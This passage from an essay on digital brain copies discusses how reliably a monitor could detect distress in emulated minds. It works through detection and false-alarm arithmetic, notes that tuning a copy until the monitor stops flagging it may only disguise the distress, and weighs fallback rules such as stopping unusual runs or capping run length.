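Lawsuits and inspections can help a distressed copy only if someone recognises its distress. Suppose a monitor for the 20 lifelike copies learned to recognise distress from recordings of healthy brains, where it catches 90% of distress and raises a false alarm in 10% of calm cases. If the copies were similar enough to those brains, the monitor would on average pass 4.5 of the 5 calm copies and 1.5 of the 15 distressed ones, so 25% of the copies it passed would be in distress.

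But faulty copies may be in states that no healthy brain enters. If the monitor detects only half of the distressed copies and wrongly flags 30% of the calm ones, it passes an average of 7.5 distressed copies and 3.5 calm ones. So 68% of the copies that pass are in distress, only slightly less than the 75% without a monitor.

Tuning makes this worse because if developers adjust a copy until the monitor stops detecting distress, some of their changes will remove the distress and others will only change it into a form that the monitor doesn't recognise. The copy's own reports have the same weakness. Emma's makers could shape her until she said that she was happy to do people's taxes, but that would be poor evidence of how she felt. Metzinger thinks that machines might suffer in ways we can't imagine, and that we might never find out.

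A cruder rule, which does not require recognising distress, would be to stop any run whose activity moves far outside the range recorded from the original brain. This would also stop many harmless runs, and it would miss a copy in ordinary human despair, because that is within the normal range. Developers would still need a monitor for familiar kinds of distress to catch those cases.

Developers can also limit the length of each run. If they capped all 1,000 runs in the table at 10 seconds of subjective time, the whole series would last less than three hours, and the 15 distressed copies would suffer for a combined two and a half minutes instead of 1,500 hours. Ten seconds is long enough to check firing rates and simple reflexes but too short to show whether a copy can hold a conversation or whether its mood will collapse after a month, so at some point developers would have to let a copy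 run for longer.
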